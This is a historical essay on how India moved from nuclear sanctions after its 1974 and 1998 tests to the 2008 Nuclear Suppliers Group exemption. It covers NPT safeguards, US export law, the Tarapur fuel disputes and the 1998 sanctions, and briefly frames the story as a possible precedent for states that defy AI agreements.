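# How India went from nuclear sanctions to the 2008 civil nuclear deal, and whether large AI states could follow

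## The nuclear rules India stayed outside

India is one of a handful of states that never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1968 agreement under which nearly every country without nuclear weapons has promised not to build any. Other governments penalized India after it exploded a nuclear device in 1974 and again after it tested weapons in 1998. In 2008, the United States and the other countries that export reactors and uranium opened civil nuclear trade to India, although it kept its weapons and still had not signed the treaty. A large state that defied an international agreement on artificial intelligence might hope for the same treatment.

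Both the penalties and the later exemption worked through a small set of legal categories, and those categories make little sense without some physics.

### How a power reactor makes bomb material

Natural uranium is almost entirely uranium-238. Only about 0.7 percent is uranium-235, a lighter form whose atoms split easily when a neutron hits them. Each split releases heat and a few neutrons, which go on to split other atoms. A power reactor keeps this chain reaction steady and uses the heat to make steam for a turbine. But many of the neutrons hit uranium-238 instead, and an atom that absorbs one usually turns into plutonium-239 over several days. Plutonium-239 splits about as easily as uranium-235 and works in a bomb. A reactor that runs on ordinary uranium fuel therefore makes plutonium whether or not its owner wants it. A large reactor makes roughly 200 kilograms a year, and inspectors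 consider about 8 kilograms enough for a weapon.

A state can't use that plutonium straight away, because it makes up roughly 1 percent of the used fuel and the rest includes waste so radioactive that people can work on it only from behind thick shielding. The state first has to reprocess the fuel, which means dissolving it and chemically separating out the plutonium. Enrichment, the other route to a bomb, needs no reactor. It raises the share of uranium-235, usually by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges. Most power reactors need 3 to 5 percent uranium-235 and a weapon needs about 90 percent, but the same machines can produce both.

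Governments guard enrichment and reprocessing technology more closely than reactors because a country with reactors but no enrichment or reprocessing plant has no fissile material, meaning plutonium or highly enriched uranium in a form that can sustain the chain reaction in a weapon. Most of India's power reactors use heavy water, which lets them run on natural uranium, so India could expand nuclear power with little enrichment while plutonium accumulated in its used fuel.

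### The treaty and its cut-off date

Five of the eleven articles in the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), contain its core bargain. In Article I, the states with nuclear weapons promise not to pass them to anyone or help others make them. In Article II, the states without them promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons or "other nuclear explosive devices". Some engineers in the 1960s hoped to dig canals and harbours with nuclear charges, but the drafters ruled this out for states without weapons because the same charges could destroy a city.

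Under Article III, the states without weapons also accept safeguards, meaning accounting and inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to detect any diversion of nuclear material to weapons. In exchange, they get access to peaceful nuclear technology under Article IV and a promise in Article VI that all parties will negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, though with no deadline.

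The treaty also bars its parties from supplying nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to process it, to any state without nuclear weapons unless safeguards apply. This rule covers buyers that never signed, so a country could not escape all conditions by staying out. Suppliers would argue for years about how much of a buyer's nuclear programme those safeguards had to cover.

India's difficulty was Article IX of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China qualified, China having first tested in October 1964. India had not exploded a device by the cutoff, so it could join only as a state without nuclear weapons. It would have had to renounce the bomb for as long as it stayed in the treaty and open all its nuclear work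 to inspectors. A later test could not change its status. The date is also hard to change, because an amendment needs the approval of a majority of all parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every party on the IAEA's board, and it binds only the governments that ratify it.

Staying outside the NPT gave India one legal advantage, because its nuclear tests could not break a treaty it had never joined. After the 1998 tests, Jaswant Singh, an adviser to the Indian prime minister, wrote in *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (1998) that India had violated no international agreement in either 1974 or 1998. He was clearly right about the NPT, but his claim is more doubtful for India's earlier supply contracts with Canada and the United States.

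### Haves and have-nots

Since 1968, Indian governments have objected that the treaty gives two groups of states different rights and permanently fixes the membership of the better-off group. M.A. Husain, one of India's disarmament negotiators, set out the public case in a top-secret paper while the draft was on its way to the UN General Assembly. His *Note from Ambassador M.A. Husain, 'NPT and Security Assurances'* (1968) listed four complaints: the five nuclear powers could go on enlarging their own arsenals, which diplomats call vertical proliferation; nothing tied the treaty firmly to disarmament; it would hamper peaceful nuclear work in countries without weapons; and only those countries would have to admit inspectors.

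India's criticism of the NPT grew sharper over time. The treaty had left its duration to be decided after 25 years, and on 11 May 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. Six days later the upper house of the Indian parliament debated the subject. Rajya Sabha's *Need of Having a National Consensus for India's Nuclear Policy* (1995) records that the foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, called the NPT flawed because it made nuclear weapons legitimate in the hands of five countries. Another member complained that the world was split into nuclear haves and have-nots. Three years later Singh made the best-known version of the argument, under the label "nuclear apartheid". Singh asked why deterrence would not work for India, which had fought a war with China and several with Pakistan, if Western governments believed it kept them safe.

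The complaint accurately describes the treaty's text. Only states without nuclear weapons must accept inspections, and the promise to disarm is vague, unlike the promise not to build weapons. Defenders usually answer that the treaty had the narrower purpose of stopping more countries from getting the bomb, and that a world with five nuclear powers is safer than one with twenty.

Husain privately accepted much of that answer. He conceded in the note that most governments understood the treaty to be about the spread of weapons to new countries, so India's point about existing arsenals was "purely tactical" and not very convincing. He called India's distinction between peaceful and military explosions "scientifically untenable". He also advised against making too much of the Chinese bomb. If China looked like the main reason for India's refusal, the nuclear powers might remove that reason by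 offering India security guarantees. Emphasizing the Chinese bomb might also strengthen the Indians who wanted one.

Other officials were as frank about motives. Nine days after Husain's note, P.N. Haksar, secretary to Prime Minister Indira Gandhi, sent her draft instructions for India's delegate. He opened the draft, *instructions to India's Representative to UN on Non-Proliferation Treaty* (Haksar, 1968), by saying that India should judge the treaty, like other political events, by its own interests. A. Vinod Kumar, a researcher at an Indian defence institute who has worked through these papers, argued in *NPT@50* (Kumar, 2020) that idealist language masked a decision about national interest, including the wish to keep a weapons option open.

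The papers bear out most of that. Husain's note assumes that India would refuse to sign and is mostly about how to present the refusal. The papers are weaker evidence that the principle was a sham. Husain thought it entirely fair to press the nuclear powers harder on disarmament, and Kumar also records that India had been asking for a broad disarmament treaty since the early 1960s, before China tested a nuclear weapon. China had not signed either, but it could join the treaty as a recognised nuclear power whenever it liked, while India, which it had defeated in 1962, could join only without nuclear weapons. An Indian official could therefore oppose those terms both on principle, as unjust, and out of national interest, as dangerous.

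When the General Assembly endorsed the treaty on 12 June 1968, by 95 votes to 4, India was among 21 states that abstained. This fitted Husain's advice not to lead any opposition or needlessly offend Washington and Moscow. The roll call in the IAEA's bulletin shows that France, Brazil and Argentina also abstained, but all three later joined the treaty. India's position has barely changed. An Indian delegate at the UN ruled out joining as a state without weapons, in remarks carried by domain-b's *Joining nuclear ban treaty out of question, India reiterates at UN meet*. Another was still calling for "non-discriminatory" disarmament in October 2026, according to Prokerala's *India offers to put no-first-use of nuclear weapons commitment into multilateral legal agreement*.

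### A country with two reactors

Much of the later bargaining over India concerned how much inspectors could examine. To illustrate the choices, suppose a country has two power reactors. It bought the first from abroad and built the second itself.

The foreign seller wanted assurance, so the country signed an agreement that puts the first reactor and its fuel under safeguards. The IAEA calls this an item-specific agreement, and a plainer name is "facility safeguards". Inspectors check the operator's records against the fuel that goes in and comes out, and the IAEA backs up these checks with tamper-proof seals and cameras. The inspectors can be fairly confident that nobody has taken plutonium from the first reactor, but they never see the second. The government can reprocess the second reactor's used fuel and make bombs from the plutonium without breaking any safeguards agreement.

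If the same country joins the NPT as a state without nuclear weapons, it must accept full-scope safeguards, which the IAEA calls comprehensive. According to the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*, the government must give the agency lists of all its nuclear material and facilities, and the agency checks that the lists are correct and complete. The lists must include the second reactor and any reprocessing plant, so the country could continue a weapons programme only by hiding it from the agency.

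In the early 1990s, two states with comprehensive agreements were found to have undeclared nuclear material and activities, and in response the IAEA's board approved a model Additional Protocol in 1997 (IAEA, 2021). With a full protocol in force, the two-reactor country would also have to report on its uranium mines, its nuclear waste, its factories for nuclear equipment and some research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors could arrive at short notice and collect environmental samples away from the declared sites (Congressional Research Service, 2017). Traces in dust from these samples can reveal an undeclared enrichment or reprocessing plant.

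The protocol means much less in a country that has only facility safeguards. According to the IAEA, a state with a comprehensive agreement that adopts the protocol must accept all of it, but a state with an item-specific agreement may choose which measures to accept. If the two-reactor country stays outside the NPT and signs a protocol on those terms, inspectors may have no more access to the second reactor than before.

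According to the IAEA, 181 states had comprehensive safeguards agreements in force by September 2022, and only India, Israel and Pakistan had item-specific ones. The five recognised nuclear powers have a milder arrangement, in which each offers a list of facilities and the agency chooses which to inspect. Indian officials had this contrast in mind when they called the Non-Proliferation Treaty unequal.

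### Who may sell, and who can change the rules

The United States controls its nuclear exports in stages, under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The two governments first need a cooperation agreement under section 123 of the Act, known as a "123 Agreement". *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India* (Kerr, 2011), a report written for Congress, lists the nine conditions such an agreement must meet. They include permanent safeguards on whatever the United States supplies, full-scope safeguards if the buyer is a state without weapons, American consent before any enrichment or reprocessing, and a right to take the goods back if the buyer explodes a nuclear device. The agreement doesn't guarantee trade, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the American civil nuclear regulator, still has to license the exports, and it too must check for full-scope safeguards. Section 129 of the Act ends exports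 to any state without recognised weapons status that explodes a device after 10 March 1978. The president can waive these requirements on finding that they would seriously harm American non-proliferation aims or otherwise endanger national security. However, an agreement that the president has exempted from any of the nine conditions takes effect only if both houses of Congress approve it.

American law uses the treaty's definition of a nuclear-weapon state, including its cut-off date, so India remained a "non-nuclear-weapon state" even after it tested weapons in 1998. It could not accept full-scope safeguards without giving those weapons up, and the tests had also brought it under section 129. Unless it disarmed, it could get American reactors only if the president and Congress made an exception.

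Other countries sell reactors and uranium too, and the main exporters coordinate their terms through the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), which they set up after India's 1974 test. The NSG's guidelines are not a treaty. Each government applies them through its own export licences, and no court hears complaints against a government that ignores them. Decisions need consensus, so any member, however small, can block a change. But if no member objects, the group can change a rule at a single meeting, without ratification. An exception for India therefore required only that a few dozen governments not object, whereas amending the NPT would have taken the votes of dozens of governments and then years of ratifications.

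On 6 September 2008, the NSG exempted India from its full-scope safeguards condition. Kerr recounts that the United States created the group as a direct response to India's first nuclear test in 1974, and that a later American administration urged it to grant the exemption. India is the only country for which the group has agreed to set the condition aside. Israel and Pakistan, which had also stayed outside the NPT and built weapons, received no such exemption.

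## 1974 to 1992: the first test, new export rules and the fuel that kept arriving

India's first nuclear test, in May 1974, started an argument among nuclear exporters over whether to require full-scope safeguards. They took eighteen years to agree on this condition, which they later set aside for India. For most of those years, India kept receiving foreign reactor fuel.

### What counted as peaceful

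The plutonium for the test came from CIRUS, a research reactor at Trombay, near Mumbai. Canada supplied the reactor, and the United States supplied the heavy water it needed to run on natural uranium. According to CNDP (2022), an Indian anti-nuclear coalition, the reactor was first called "Canada India Reactor", and the "US" was added after the American sale. A plant in the same complex reprocessed the used fuel.

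Inspectors did not track the plutonium from CIRUS. Canada had agreed to provide the reactor before the IAEA existed, and partly for that reason it came without safeguards, according to *Finally a functional regime* (Stewart, 2025), a history of the Nuclear Suppliers Group. India promised peaceful use instead. In *Indian Nuclear Explosion* (1974), David Schneider, the diplomat in charge of the American embassy in Delhi on the day of the test, reported that India had agreed in 1956 to use the heavy water only in connection with research into, and use of, atomic energy "for peaceful purposes". The 1960 sales contract repeated the phrase.

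Neither document settled whether an explosion could be peaceful. India thought it could be. The State Department (1970) took the opposite view in a telegram quoting the contract, and American diplomats then told India that plutonium from CIRUS could not be used in an explosive for any purpose. Pierre Trudeau, Canada's prime minister, also warned India directly, according to *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011), a collection of declassified records from the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington.

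Just after eight in the morning on 18 May 1974, Indian scientists set off their device more than 100 metres under the Rajasthan desert. It was an implosion device, in which ordinary explosives squeezed plutonium to produce a runaway chain reaction. A news report from the day, reprinted by Dawn (2024), put the blast at 10 to 15 kilotons, comparable with the bombs that destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Two hours later India's foreign secretary, Kewal Singh, called Schneider in. *Telegram 6591 From the Embassy in India to the Department of State* (Schneider, 1974) records Singh's explanation that India wanted to keep up with nuclear techniques for mining and earth moving, and remained absolutely opposed to military uses. Schneider replied that the United States did not believe anyone could tell a peaceful explosion from a military one. India's own negotiator, Husain, had privately made the same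 point six years earlier.

Whether India broke its promise depends on whose definition of "peaceful" applies. Schneider reviewed what Indian officials had said about explosives before the test and found no deception, since they had admitted to studying the subject. They were less candid afterwards. An Indian ambassador called the device entirely Indian in material, technology and personnel. In hearings published as the U.S. Senate's *The Issue of Whether to Ship Nuclear Fuel to India* (1980), Stanford professor Henry Rowen told senators that this was a lie. He had a good case, because the reactor was Canadian and could not have run without heavy water. India broke the promise as both suppliers had explained it, but they had explained it only after the sale, and the loose wording let India deny any breach.

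### Canada leaves and Washington keeps quiet

Canada's foreign minister, Mitchell Sharp, immediately suspended nuclear cooperation and all other aid except food, fertilizer and an agreement to roll over Indian debt, according to The Statesman, an Indian newspaper. Some Canadian ministers hoped to resume the partnership, but Sharp's successor, Allan MacEachen, thought India had been duplicitous. By February 1975 Canada had also cancelled a permit for nuclear equipment, Indira Gandhi told the Indian parliament, according to *Permit cancelled* (1975) in The Press. The two governments then failed to agree on tighter safeguards, and Canada formally ended the relationship in May 1976, according to Martin's *Canadian Nuclear Cooperation with India & Pakistan*.

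The American response was much milder. The day after the test, Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, was negotiating in the Middle East. Kissinger (1974) cabled the White House that it would be "highly unwise to organize a worldwide reaction". He argued that a campaign would antagonize India for no benefit, since the test must have come from a long-term programme, and American "breastbeating" would hardly affect other countries. He ordered officials to volunteer nothing, but if asked, they could repeat in a low-key manner that the United States opposed the spread of nuclear weapons.

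In September 1972, Schneider had told British diplomats that a weak American reaction to an Indian test would suggest Washington would also acquiesce if other countries followed India, according to National Security Archive records. A government study that month had recommended ways to discourage a test, but Kissinger did not act on it. Neither he nor President Richard Nixon saw much value in the NPT.

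The heavy water gave Washington another reason to stay quiet. In June 1974 Kissinger admitted to Sharp that American safeguards had also been "lousy", according to the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014). In public Kissinger pointed to a Canadian reactor without appropriate safeguards, as quoted by Artistes pour la paix in *Canada's plutonium mishap in India was 50 years ago this week*. The United States was also supplying fuel to a power station at Tarapur, north of Mumbai, and wanted assurances that India would not use plutonium from the station in explosives. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Staff Paper on NSSM 156*, an internal memo from August 1974, advised leaving the heavy-water question until talks on those assurances had finished.

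Kissinger was probably right that protest would not move India. Twelve days after the test, the American embassy judged in a cable released by the National Security Archive (1974) that the Indians had expected criticism but no effective retaliation. The reaction had shaken them somewhat, but the embassy thought that foreign pressure could strengthen Gandhi's government at home. Canada imposed the harshest penalty and obtained neither wider inspections nor a promise not to test again. The Soviet Union, which did not criticize the test, supplied fuel and equipment when Canada stopped.

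### The holdouts give way

Kissinger also predicted that American protests would have little effect on other countries' programmes. That soon stopped mattering, because Canada and the United States began to use supplies of fuel and reactors as leverage. *The smiling Buddha effect* (O'Mahoney, 2020), named after the test's supposed code name, traces what happened in Italy, Japan and South Korea, which had all signed the NPT but not ratified it.

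At first the test made ratification harder. Officials in the Italian foreign ministry used it as a reason to delay. In Japan, Prime Minister Kakuei Tanaka said publicly that ratification was under serious reconsideration. The head of the country's nuclear materials centre told American diplomats that two months earlier no politician would have openly argued for keeping a nuclear option, but that the right wing of the ruling party now did so routinely.

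Suppliers then began pressing other countries to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Nixon had ruled out "arm twisting" for this purpose in 1969, but by August 1974 Kissinger's advisers had persuaded him to try it, with Italy as the main target. American officials hinted to Italy that nuclear fuel and export credits would be less secure outside the NPT. Trudeau was blunter on a visit to Rome in March 1975, saying he would consider Italy's request for uranium only after it had ratified the treaty. Italy ratified on 2 May, and its prime minister, Aldo Moro, explained that Western suppliers had made their uranium conditional on it.

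South Korea also ratified the treaty in 1975, after Canada made a reactor sale depend on it. With Japan, Kissinger first had to reverse his own earlier message. He and Nixon had secretly told the Japanese that the United States did not want them to ratify, so that China would stay unsure of Japan's intentions. Japan ratified in June 1976, after American officials had repeatedly retracted this message and suggested that treaty members would find it easier to buy nuclear goods.

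The evidence is strongest for Italy, where Moro gave the reason himself. O'Mahoney grants that Japan had other concerns, including its negotiations with the IAEA. The West German and Dutch parliaments had approved the treaty before India's test, so their ratifications do not belong on the list. Still, it is fairly clear that a supplier's threat worked much better on Italy, Japan and South Korea than on India. Those three countries wanted large nuclear power programmes, depended on imports and had no bomb to give up, while India already had its own plutonium and a working explosive.

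### Seven exporters and one refusal

Kissinger's staff also wanted the exporting countries to agree on common terms, so that a buyer refused by one could not go to another. In August 1974 Kissinger decided to approach the Soviet Union and France. The Nuclear Suppliers Group began with seven members: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan. France had not signed the NPT and worried about joining what poorer countries would see as a cartel. According to the National Security Archive, Kissinger won the French over by promising that the group would decide by consensus. India's supporters had to work under the same rule in 2008.

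By late 1975 the seven had settled most of their guidelines. A buyer without recognised nuclear-weapon status had to promise not to use the goods in any nuclear explosion, which removed the ambiguity India had exploited. The exporters also listed items they would sell only under IAEA safeguards and promised restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology.

The seven suppliers could not agree on how much of a buyer's nuclear programme the safeguards should cover. Canada, Britain and the United States wanted full-scope safeguards, which would cover all of it. Britain counted four of the seven in favour and two more willing to follow if France did, but France refused. British officials then proposed a compromise they called "contamination", under which inspectors would gain access to any plant that safeguarded material passed through. That failed too, so a supplier could still sell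 an inspected reactor to a country that made plutonium in an uninspected one.

The IAEA published the guidelines in February 1978, after the group had stopped meeting. Stewart says the group last met that decade in September 1977, and blames the deadlock with France and a shift of interest in Washington, where President Jimmy Carter's officials cared more about stopping reprocessing. Britain had learned as early as 1976 that Pakistan might be seeking inverters, electrical devices that can drive enrichment centrifuges but also have ordinary industrial uses. Because the group was no longer meeting, British officials had to ask other manufacturing countries one at a time to stop selling them.

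### The fuel for Tarapur

The United States Congress went ahead without France. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, which Carter signed on 10 March 1978, made full-scope safeguards a condition of American nuclear exports to any country without recognised weapons status. To allow time for negotiations, the condition applied only to export applications filed after 10 September 1979, and to earlier applications if the first shipment would occur after 10 March 1980. The House committee that worked on the bill named India and South Africa as the countries it would affect most.

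Tarapur was the obvious test case. Its reactors, unlike most that India built later, need enriched uranium. Under a 30-year agreement signed in 1963, the United States guaranteed the fuel supply and India could use only American fuel there. India accepted safeguards on the station and agreed not to reprocess the used fuel without American consent, but it tied those obligations to continued fuel deliveries. Rowen told the U.S. Senate that the used fuel at Tarapur contained more than 1,000 kilograms of plutonium by 1980. By the inspectors' measure, that is enough for over a hundred weapons.

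In April 1978 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission declined to approve a fuel shipment to India and sent the decision to President Carter. He approved it, and the House voted 227 to 181 not to block him. In March 1979 another shipment went ahead over the written objections of two of the five commissioners, Victor Gilinsky and Peter Bradford. They warned that the new law would soon force an end to supplies and that India might then consider itself free of its obligations.

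Two more applications were pending when the grace period ended. The applicant had filed both before September 1979, but no fuel had left by March 1980. The State Department argued that the deadline applied to the planned shipping date, and that both shipments had been due in time. The commission's lawyer, Leonard Bickwit, called this position "not defensible" in *Application of Sections 127 and 128 of the Atomic Energy Act* (1980). Under the department's reading, he argued, the government could wait years to approve a 1975 application to send highly enriched uranium to South Africa and still not have to ask for full-scope safeguards, which was plainly not what Congress had wanted. Bickwit also noted that two years of talks had not changed India's policy, and that Gandhi, who had just returned to power, would not rule out more "peaceful" explosions.

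On 16 May 1980 the commission decided it could not find that the applications met the legal conditions, and referred them to Carter. (The online text of his message to Congress misdates this decision to 1989.) The law let the president overrule the commission on non-proliferation or security grounds, and on 19 June Carter ordered the export of 39,718 kilograms of low-enriched uranium, along with spare parts.

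Carter (1980), in *Export of Special Nuclear Material and Components to India*, argued that the shipment would keep India talking about safeguards and further explosions, preserve inspections and other controls on the American fuel already there, and deny India the argument that Washington had broken the agreement and so freed it to reprocess. He also wanted closer ties with "a key South Asian democracy" after the upheaval in Iran and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. He accepted the State Department's view of the dates and so denied that he was making an exception to the full-scope rule. This was the weakest part of his message, since he was using the override only because the commission had rejected that view.

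Senator John Glenn chaired hearings on the shipment. He had sponsored the 1978 Act, and his name was later attached to the sanctions India faced in 1998. He feared that the United States could hardly refuse fuel to any other country after supplying India. He said that if the president went ahead, Congress should consider rewriting the Act to admit that the government was deciding case by case. Rowen called the plutonium at Tarapur "a kind of hostage". India was in effect demanding fuel until 1993 in return for controls that would lapse then anyway. Rowen conceded that giving in to a blackmailer sometimes makes sense, though not as a general rule.

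Carter's argument about safeguards deserves more credit than his critics gave it. Stopping the fuel could have immediately left India free to reprocess spent fuel containing over a tonne of plutonium, and thirteen years of inspection were worth something even if nothing followed. But by the same argument, any country could gain leverage by buying American fuel for long enough to build up a large store of it.

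On 18 September 1980 the House voted 298 to 98 to block the shipment. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the episode quotes press reports that the shipment's supporters thought India was being punished for its closeness to Moscow. Blocking the shipment also required a majority in the Senate. Carter telephoned wavering senators from his plane, and on 24 September, after more than seven hours of debate, the Senate rejected the resolution against the shipment by 48 votes to 46. The fuel was sent even though 344 of the 490 members of Congress who voted had voted to stop it. The procedure favoured the president because opponents had to win in both chambers. For the later 123 Agreement with India, supporters had to win in both chambers instead.

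### France takes over, then closes the door

American officials did not want to repeat this fight every year. Sarkar (2019), in *Not Much beyond "Carterpuri"*, found that by late 1979 they had already settled on having France take over the American commitment to fuel Tarapur. They wanted a supplier other than the Soviet Union so that Moscow would not gain from an American withdrawal. Gandhi and Ronald Reagan, Carter's successor, agreed on the change in 1982.

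France could do this because it had stayed outside the NPT and had refused to demand full-scope safeguards. That refusal had frustrated American negotiators in the 1970s, but it was now useful to them because the reactors could keep running and the fuel could stay under safeguards without a change to American law. India kept both its unsafeguarded plants and its freedom to test.

GAO, Congress's audit office, reviewed the 1978 Act in *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act Of 1978 Should Be Selectively Modified* (1981). It found that the Act had had limited short-term effect and had caused much resentment among trading partners. Neither India nor South Africa had accepted full-scope safeguards. Twelve more countries had ratified the NPT since 1978, but GAO could not tell how far American policy was responsible. It still advised keeping the law as a long-term effort, because it thought a single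 exporter could achieve little until others adopted similar terms.

That took another decade. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors uncovered a secret nuclear weapons programme in Iraq. The Nuclear Suppliers Group met that March for the first time in more than thirteen years. France dropped its objection to full-scope safeguards and joined the NPT in August 1992. The same year, the group made such safeguards a condition of all significant new nuclear exports to countries without recognised weapons status. It allowed exceptions for safety and for existing contracts, though it expected members to bring those contracts into line as soon as possible.

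The change was more serious for India than the American law of 1978. That law had cut off one supplier, and another had replaced it, but from 1992 every member of the group had promised to apply the same condition. Stewart mentions that within two years there was concern that Russia was breaking this promise by supplying India with enriched uranium and a power plant.

### What isolation cost, and what it taught

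India lost much of the foreign technical help that had sustained its civilian programme, according to another National Security Archive collection. Canada had also sold India CANDU heavy-water power reactors, which were separate from CIRUS. The record on openparliament.ca shows that a Canadian minister told parliament in 1998 that India had not used CANDU technology for the 1974 device. The cut-off nevertheless left the second CANDU reactor in Rajasthan unfinished. Indian engineers completed it, and it began commercial operation only in 1981.

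India went on to build new stations from the Canadian design, including one near Madras that started producing power in the mid-1980s, according to Electricity Forum, a trade publication. In 1984 Indian planners aimed for 10,000 megawatts of nuclear capacity by 2000, but in 2000 the country had about 2,700, roughly the output of three large Western reactors. Tight budgets and overconfident planning contributed to the shortfall along with the embargo, and nobody has a reliable way to separate the causes. Isolation forced India to learn to make heavy water, fuel and large reactor parts that other countries could buy.

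It also left more of the programme closed to inspectors, because no foreign seller could set conditions on a reactor built with Indian parts and fuelled with Indian uranium. On the day of the 1974 test, State Department analysts told Kissinger that two large unsafeguarded reactors already under construction could eventually produce enough plutonium for 50 to 70 weapons, according to National Security Archive records. Canada's departure removed the one supplier that might have bargained for access to such plants. CIRUS, the reactor that had started the dispute, kept running until 2010.

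## May 1998: the sanctions and what they cost India

After its 1974 test, India waited 24 years before it exploded another nuclear device. The test had given its scientists a working explosive but not a dependable weapon, and they kept asking for permission to conduct another test. *Learning to Think the Unthinkable* (Fair, 2005) describes four occasions before 1998 when prime ministers considered one. Indira Gandhi agreed to a test in 1982 or 1983 but changed her mind within a day. In 1995, American satellites spotted preparations under P.V. Narasimha Rao, and President Bill Clinton telephoned to urge him to stop. Atal Bihari Vajpayee of the Hindu nationalist Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) approved a test in 1996, but withdrew permission because his new government might not survive a confidence vote. By the time it lost the vote, scientists had already put at least one device in a shaft. I.K.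 Gujral turned the scientists down in 1997.

### Five explosions in three days

Vajpayee returned to office in March 1998 at the head of a 13-party coalition. On 11 May India tested three nuclear devices at Pokhran, the Rajasthan site of its 1974 test, and on 13 May it tested two more. According to the official Indian figures in the Congressional Research Service's *India-Pakistan Nuclear Tests and U.S. Response*, the largest blast was 43 kilotons and came from a thermonuclear device, in which a fission bomb ignites a second stage of fusion fuel. An ordinary fission bomb produced 12 kilotons, and the other three devices produced less than one kiloton each. But a former head of India's Atomic Energy Commission told reporters that most of the largest explosion's energy came from fission and that the device was not a full hydrogen bomb.

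The tests surprised American intelligence. Indian leaders had reportedly told visiting American officials in April that no change in nuclear policy was imminent. Pakistan announced five tests of its own on 28 May and a sixth two days later.

In a letter to Clinton dated 12 May, Vajpayee blamed a "deteriorating security [and] nuclear environment" and referred indirectly to China and Pakistan. His defence minister had just called China the greater threat, but after Pakistan's tests Vajpayee said Pakistan had forced India to adopt nuclear deterrence. This shift makes the official explanation less convincing, as does the improvement in relations with China since 1993. Many analysts thought domestic politics better explained the timing, according to the Congressional Research Service. The coalition was weak, the BJP had campaigned for the bomb, and polls showed solid support for testing.

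Fair puts more weight on India's shrinking opportunity to test. Governments had made the Non-Proliferation Treaty permanent in 1995, and in 1996 they opened the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which would outlaw all nuclear explosions, for signature. Indian strategists treated a review conference due in September 1999 as a deadline. The scientists also expected later sanctions to hurt more, because India's economy was growing and opening to foreign trade and investment. Fair suggests that a government led by the rival Congress Party might have made the same decision. That is possible, but two Congress prime ministers had come close to testing and both had pulled back.

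### Seven penalties and no waiver

On 13 May Clinton imposed the sanctions required by the Glenn Amendment, a provision of the Arms Export Control Act. It applied to any country without recognised nuclear-weapon status that exploded a nuclear device, and no president had used it before. Grimmett (1999), in *Nuclear Sanctions*, sets out what the law told the American government to do:

- end foreign aid, except humanitarian aid and food;
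- stop arms sales and cancel licences for military exports;
- end financing for military purchases;
- refuse government credit, credit guarantees and other financial help;
- oppose loans from international institutions such as the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF);
- ban American banks from lending to the country's government, except for food and farm goods;
- ban exports of specified goods and technology, which in practice meant civilian items with nuclear, missile or military uses.

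The president could not waive any of these sanctions on his own. He could delay them for 30 days of congressional session by certifying that immediate action would harm national security. The Senate would then have had to consider a resolution, on a fast timetable, giving him the power to waive them. Clinton chose not to delay them. The law contained no procedure for ending sanctions, so lifting them required new legislation, which Congress began to pass that July.

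The version of the law that Congress passed in 1981 gave the president no power to waive sanctions after a nuclear test. Pakistan was then helping the United States arm the Afghan resistance against the Soviet Union, and legislators feared that Ronald Reagan would excuse a Pakistani test for the sake of that war (Leonard Weiss, a senior aide to Senator Glenn, quoted in Morrow and Carriere, *The Economic Impacts of the 1998 Sanctions on India and Pakistan*, 1999). The same rule prevented Clinton from waiving the sanctions on India in 1998.

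Officials had no regulations for applying the law and found much of it vague. It did not define "bank", "loan" or "government", which mattered because the Indian state owned many companies and banks. The State Department did not announce the details until 18 June. The Treasury drafted rules on bank lending but never issued them, according to the U.S. International Trade Commission's *Overview and Analysis of the Economic Impact of U.S. Sanctions* (1999), so the ban on bank loans never took effect.

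In the June announcement, the United States also called on India and Pakistan to stop testing nuclear weapons and missiles, to deploy neither, to sign the test ban treaty immediately and without conditions, and to stop producing fissile material for weapons. It also asked them to join talks on a treaty ending fissile material production, to control exports of sensitive technology, and to reduce tensions between them, including over Kashmir.

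This list did not include joining the NPT, although Strobe Talbott, the deputy secretary of state, still called that a long-range American goal in November. The list also had no legal connection to the penalties, so India could have met every demand and remained under sanctions until Congress acted.

### Who joined in

Fourteen other countries suspended aid to India and Pakistan, according to Morrow and Carriere, but only Japan's cuts involved large sums. Japan cancelled $30 million in grants to India and $1.2 billion in development loans, though the Congressional Research Service put the loans at nearly $1 billion. Germany held back $168 million in new aid, Sweden cancelled $119 million and Denmark froze $28 million. Canada suspended about $9.8 million and Australia $2.6 million.

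The United States got wider support for delaying loans from international institutions. On 12 June the G-8 (the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Italy, Canada, Japan and Russia) agreed to postpone lending to India and Pakistan for anything beyond basic human needs. The United States could not have delayed the loans alone, since it held less than 18 percent of the votes at the World Bank and the IMF. Even with its six main allies it had only about 45 percent, so it also needed support from others, such as the Nordic countries. The boards of these institutions rarely vote, however. If managers learn that shareholders with a majority of the votes oppose a loan, they do not present it to the board.

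Grimmett reports that the agreement delayed $1.17 billion in loans to India, including $450 million for the national power grid and $275 million for roads in the state of Haryana. Loans for health, schools and clean water continued. In June the United States did not oppose a World Bank package of $543 million for the state of Andhra Pradesh, and in December the Asian Development Bank approved $250 million for water supply and sanitation in six cities in Rajasthan.

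Britain, France and Russia went along with the delay in lending but imposed no sanctions, which especially weakened the military penalties. India did have to postpone the first flight of its new fighter, the Light Combat Aircraft, because the engines and flight controls were American. But Morrow and Carriere expected such disruption to be brief, since French and Russian arms companies were reportedly eager to replace the American suppliers.

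### Separating the sanctions from everything else

The American sanctions cost India $51.3 million in aid in 1998, a tiny amount beside its government's budget. The Export-Import Bank, which finances purchases of American goods, estimated that its withdrawal immediately affected about $500 million of pending exports to India. Another $3.5 billion might have been affected if the sanctions had lasted. The American energy company Enron had to delay a large power project south of Mumbai. It completed the financing in May 1999, with $258 million from Japan's export credit agency.

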